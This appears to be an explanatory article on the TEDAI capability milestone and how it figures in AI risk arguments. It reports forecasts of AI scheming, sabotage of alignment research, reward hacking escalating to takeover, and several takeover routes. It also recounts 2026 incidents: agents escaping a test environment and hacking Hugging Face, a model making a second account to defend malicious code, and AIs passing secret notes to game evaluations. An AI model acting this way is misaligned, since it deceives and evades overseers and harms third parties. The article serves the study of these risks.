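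In an experiment that might inform the argument, Patel and a student, Jerry Han, were training models with each year's methods on 2026 data, and with 2026 methods on each year's data, going back to 2019. Even a large effect from newer data would not settle the argument, because Greenblatt counts better filtering of web text as research, which AIs could do themselves.

The most important doubt about TEDAI is whether skill at research transfers to everything else. AI can practise research on small training runs, but nobody can build a comparable exercise for running a company for several years or negotiating a trade deal. Patel thought an automated lab might keep improving its models at everything it could measure without making them much better at such jobs.

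Greenblatt expected training on a wide range of unfamiliar situations to teach AI to learn new jobs quickly. He noted that AI had also improved greatly at hard-to-check work between GPT-4 and Mythos, and he could hardly think of a cognitive task where it had not improved at all. But AI can improve at a task and still be far worse at it than the best people, and he accepted that Mythos could be significantly worse than ordinary professionals at parts of their jobs. Within AI research, he also named decisions about very large experiments, where a company gets only a few tries, as a weak point.

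Patel thought Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that such a speed-up was plausible. The case is stronger for a burst of progress in AI research than for reaching TEDAI within a year of that burst, because TEDAI also depends on AI's skills transferring to work it cannot practise.

### Whether industry is automated before or after TEDAI

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect changes in people and organisations, rather than AI's abilities, to determine how fast AI affects the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

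Greenblatt's argument about industry partly answers this kind of view, though he made it earlier, to Patel. He said that AIs could transform the world without being good at politics or business if they were good enough at research and development, including designing chips, factories and robots. Robots could build more factories, which could make more chips and robots. Patel compared this to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and machine guns but no idea how to handle Parliament. AIs that ran their own factories would depend less on existing companies learning to use them. At first, though, they would still need sites, electricity and permits, which people control.

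Greenblatt's spring forecasts included parity across everything needed to maintain and improve AI and to win wars as a milestone for this. It requires fully autonomous manufacturing and also covers mining, construction, and military strategy and logistics. His median was late 2034, about the same as for TEDAI. Cotra's median for parity in AI production, which leaves out war, was mid-2032.

Whether parity or TEDAI comes first probably depends on the speed of takeoff. In a slow takeoff, companies and armies have years to build robots and adapt AI to particular kinds of work. AIs could then reach parity by contributing more than people across industry and war, but not yet be TEDAI because the best human experts still beat them at a fair number of cognitive tasks.

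In a fast takeoff, AI could overtake top human experts at remote work within months, before anyone had built enough robots to replace workers in mines and factories. Greenblatt's industrial milestone allows a brief period for converting existing robots and plants, but not the years it might take to build new ones. TEDAI would then arrive before the industrial milestone, and for a while the world's best engineers would be AIs that still needed people to build their designs.

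## How TEDAI is used in arguments about risk

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Greenblatt wrote *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* because he kept needing to say how capable an AI he meant when discussing misalignment. Without a stated level, one person may be worrying about a system that could sabotage a company's research while the other is picturing one that can only fix simple bugs.

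Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (April 2025) gives several reasons why capability level matters so much. More capable AIs can do more reasoning that never appears in text people can read, which makes them more likely to deliberately deceive their developers without anyone noticing. Companies also give them more work and access, with less supervision. These AIs are also better at sabotage, escaping control and holding on to power afterwards.

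Greenblatt guessed that 3x AIs would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. His figure was about 5% for 10x AIs and 25% for AIs only just capable of fully automating AI research. He gave no figure for TEDAI. He called the three estimates very uncertain, and they all assume a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment.

Models' ability to reason without writing out their steps may be improving faster than this suggests. In 2026, Greenblatt cited benchmark results in which GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve hard competition math problems without writing out any reasoning, whereas earlier models could solve only basic word problems that way. He found this extremely concerning, but warned that the model might have seen the problems in training.

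The right safeguards also depend on how capable the AI is. The research organisation RAND grades protection against theft of an AI model from SL1 to SL5, where SL5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in June 2025 that companies needed SL5 by the time they had 10x AIs, although the companies' published policies planned for only SL3 or SL4. If rivals could steal such a model at once, its developer could not slow down for safety without losing the race. Reaching SL5 probably takes at least a couple of years, so a company has to start well before it needs the protection.

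In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research asked for SL4 security or higher by the time AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company. He and AI Lab Watch both set their thresholds earlier than TEDAI, so by their standards a company that aimed to have strong security ready for TEDAI would be too late even if it kept to its schedule.

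### Could a company show that TEDAI is safe?

In January 2025, Greenblatt made the most detailed risk argument about TEDAI itself. It concerned "high-assurance safety cases", which are structured, auditable arguments that an AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. He suggested that a company's total risk over its lifetime should be below 0.25%. He estimated that if companies built TEDAI within four years, the chance they would make such a case for all their dangerous models was below 20%.

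One reason was security. He thought TEDAI would very likely require SL5, and that no company was likely to achieve it in four years.

Another was scheming, in which an AI hides its aims and works against its developers. Greenblatt gave about a 15% chance that the AI's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models would all look reassuring, which he thought might lower his estimate of the probability of scheming to 3%. Reaching 0.25% would take a further twelvefold reduction. A company could try to restrict and monitor the AI so that it could do little harm even if it were scheming, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that no affordable version of this would reduce the risk tenfold.

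The remaining hope was that earlier AIs would speed up the safety work. Greenblatt imagined, quite optimistically, a year with 3x AIs followed by a year with 10x AIs, and assumed that delays and other difficulties would waste half the benefit. That gave about six extra years of work, five of them from the 10x AIs. But the company would then need to show that the 10x AIs had not sabotaged the work, and he doubted they would be much less likely to scheme than TEDAI.

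He did not expect companies to stop if they could not make the case, because a pause might last many years and would ruin a company's position unless its rivals paused too. He thought a company that was notably more responsible than the others often shouldn't pause alone, because it could use its AIs to reduce the danger from everyone else's. He thought a company would probably continue even if it believed it was imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year.

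The forecast of less than 20% applies only if TEDAI arrives by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's median is just before that deadline, but Greenblatt's and Lifland's are around 2033, which would leave much more time. The argument also depends on a strict standard. Greenblatt thought a case that risk would stay below 5% would be more feasible, though it would probably still require SL5.

Experts also disagree about whether safety cases would make advanced AI much safer. According to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, supporters value safety cases because they are more flexible than rigid rules, while sceptics expect them to have little effect on less responsible companies and to give false assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that the safety cases written for AI so far are less effective because they depart from established methods in safety-critical industries.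 Better methods could make a case easier to judge, but would not supply the missing evidence about scheming.

### Why trust has to come early

Greenblatt chose TEDAI for this argument partly because it can replace virtually everyone who does cognitive work. If people could trust a TEDAI, it could take over making its successors safe. He thought a sound safety case for TEDAI might therefore be nearly enough to avoid every risk that human work could have avoided.

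The same fact is also a reason for alarm, because once human help adds nothing to research, people can no longer rely on their own skill to find and correct flaws in an AI's work. AI then has to do the safety work, including the checking. To have good grounds for trusting the AI, people need to gather evidence earlier, while they can still judge it.

The premise that human help adds nothing nearly follows from the definition of TEDAI, but "virtually all" allows exceptions, and safety research could be one. Much of safety research is harder to check than the work of making AI more capable. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said it is much easier to hire someone who can improve part of a company's training process than someone who can think carefully about the risks of a new training method. People might therefore still be able to contribute to safety research after AI has overtaken them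 at making models more capable.

People who can't do the work may still be able to check it. A mathematician can use a computer to check a proof that nobody could have found unaided. But many results don't come with a proof. In a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said that an AI searching for a cancer cure might direct laboratory experiments that the people running them didn't understand.

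People can also lose the ability to check AI's work long before TEDAI because there is too much of it. In 2026, Greenblatt helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators had over a thousand extremely long records of agents that had run for several days. They had to rely heavily on other AIs to analyse the records, and although these AIs were about as capable as the agents under investigation, they often missed key details or were confidently wrong.

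Whether AI has to take over safety work depends on how fast companies move. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that he would be much more optimistic if developers paused for an extended period around the point where AI could run an AI company. People could then study the AIs and get a lot of safety work out of them before building anything stronger. Without a pause, he hoped for a gradual handover. A company would first use AIs under safeguards to stop them from sabotaging their work, then build an AI that its safety staff were willing to hand their own work to. Eventually it would let a trusted AI run the whole organisation.

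Before such a handover, people would need reasons to trust the AI's judgement as well as its motives. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt imagined AIs that try hard to help but report that they can't make the next generation safe in time. Patel said he would be sceptical of such a warning, because the AI might only be repeating what its training had taught it to say. Greenblatt shared that worry, and also feared that a company might treat a justified warning as a fault and train the AI to stop giving it.

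Hobbhahn thought people would need to establish trust in AI well before TEDAI. He expected a bad outcome by default if the first AI to speed up research significantly, for example tenfold, was scheming successfully. But that AI need not be perfect. Each generation could be more trustworthy than the last if the AI is good enough to find and fix its successors' faults, or worse if it hides problems to make its work look successful. People need good evidence about which of these is happening by the time AI takes over the safety work.

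### Is TEDAI too late a marker?

All this suggests that the decisive period comes at or before full automation of AI research. The takeover scenario Greenblatt described to Patel starts then. If a company waited for TEDAI before deciding whether to trust its AIs, untrusted AIs would already have designed the TEDAI and written its training exercises, and might also have run its safety tests.

Greenblatt thought that if progress was very fast, 10x AIs might be even harder to prove safe than TEDAI. The 10x AIs could help with a safety case for TEDAI, but a case for the 10x AIs would have to rely on much weaker help. He also expects AI that can beat people at any job to follow full automation of AI research within about a year, which would leave little time to correct a mistake.

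TEDAI may be a better marker for when a takeover becomes possible. In an old forecast, Greenblatt estimated that, without countermeasures, an immediate takeover would become very plausible about half a year after AI could do virtually all remote work, a milestone close to TEDAI. He has since changed his dates, but the order could still hold. If it does, people would lose their best chance to prevent a takeover well before any AI could carry one out.

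### Taking over without robots

An AI that still depends on people for its electricity and chips may not be able to take over, however clever it is. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described AI supremacy over the whole production chain, a point much later than TEDAI. By then, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and she thought it would be "trivial" for AIs to take over the world if they wanted to.

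Cotra was describing when a takeover would be easy, and AIs might manage one with much less capability. Greenblatt described several routes to takeover to 80,000 Hours, some of which would not need AI far above human level. In the one he thought might be the most plausible, AIs appear to behave well for years while secretly sabotaging the research meant to check their alignment. People, pleased with the new medicines and economic growth, keep building factories and robots. The AIs seize control only if people become an obstacle, and by then resistance is hopeless.

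In another route, the United States and China build competing robot armies, and the AIs running both armies turn on their owners. In a third, AIs that have escaped their company's control kill most people. Greenblatt thought AIs no smarter than people might be able to do this if they were fast and extremely well coordinated, but they would then need robots or surviving human helpers to keep industry going.

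On these accounts, the lack of robots delays a takeover but does not rule it out, because an AI can wait for people to build them. The delay helps people only if they notice the danger and are willing to shut the AIs down. Greenblatt hoped that steady progress in safety research would make waiting riskier for a misaligned AI, since people might soon detect it or replace it with a model that had different aims. The AI might then act too early and fail, giving people an attempt to study and a reason to take the threat seriously.

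He admitted that people disagree a lot about how much intelligence alone would help with a takeover. The disagreement matters less for a route he mentioned on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in which the AIs training a company's next model give it their own aims. They could do this entirely through remote work, and fewer AIs would need to cooperate.

### From cheating on tests to taking over

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt and Patel argued mostly about whether today's reward hacking, in which an AI games the measure of success instead of doing its task, could grow into an AI takeover.

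In Greenblatt's scenario, companies train AIs against cheating when they catch it but reward the cheating they miss, so the AIs learn to hide it for longer and from closer scrutiny. As the AIs take over research and much of the economy, their work becomes too complicated for people to check. By then, the AIs pursue high scores, or something close to that, in a wide range of situations. Taking control becomes the most reliable way to get them, and when some AIs try to do so, others join in.

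Patel used to think that cheating would stay narrow, because training strengthens only the tricks an AI has used. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fitted that view because it would write the expected test answers straight into its code, a habit its training had presumably rewarded.

Two incidents in 2026 were harder to explain that way. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model submitted malicious code to a real software project, and when the maintainer objected, it created a second account to argue that the code was harmless. OpenAI also reported that AIs inside the company had hacked a software distribution system and used it to leave each other secret notes that helped them in evaluations, and nobody noticed for more than a month. Greenblatt thought some models had learned a general tendency to seek high scores, though he guessed that training had often included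 something fairly similar to what they did.

Patel asked why punishing AIs for cheating would teach them to hide it, when punishment usually makes children more honest. Greenblatt replied that children have evolved social instincts and that AIs get far more practice at whatever their training rewards. Patel pointed out that AIs also get far more training in good behaviour, and that in Anthropic's audits they had become less willing to misbehave. Greenblatt agreed that this was evidence of improvement, but suspected the models usually knew they were being tested.

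Greenblatt had expected misbehaviour to become rarer but more severe, so he was surprised when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved more than its predecessor in several ways. He thought the best test was to give AIs tasks at the limit of their abilities, where he saw the most cheating. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he acknowledges that he uses AI on very hard tasks that are difficult to check, which probably makes misalignment more common or easier to see. His experience is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but a better guide to what might happen when AIs run research on their own.

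Much less evidence supports the step from cheating to takeover. Patel asked why an AI that wanted a high score would not just hack its developer, change the score and stop. Greenblatt answered that companies would secure their scoring systems and train AIs not to attack them, which might leave AIs that were willing to pursue longer-term plans. If taking over became easy enough, an AI might also do it just to keep its options open. He said it was unclear what would happen.

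Patel also doubted that AIs trained to work for one company would join a revolt by AIs at another. Greenblatt replied that models inherit traits from earlier ones in ways their developers can't easily remove. Google DeepMind found that its models kept expressing despair over their failures even after it filtered examples of this out of part of their training data. This helps explain why models from the same company might act alike, but gives much less reason to expect the same of models from rival companies. Greenblatt added that companies might let their AIs share memories that people could not read.

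Patel expected society to step in after an AI caused billions of dollars in damage or killed people. Greenblatt thought that was plausible, and that fairly ordinary, careful work might even solve the problem. But he feared that the United States and China would keep racing, or that companies would stop the visible incidents without fixing the cause. He said outsiders could not currently tell a real fix from a superficial one, because companies disclose too little about how they train their models.

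Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at around 35% or 40%, counting every route. He has said elsewhere that by "takeover" he means AIs gaining power by mostly illegitimate means, which many people might survive. AIs getting rich through trade would not count. By the end of the conversation, Patel accepted that reward hacking could become extremely destructive, but he still did not think a takeover was very likely. Greenblatt said if one happened, it would probably be for some odd reason that neither of them had mentioned.
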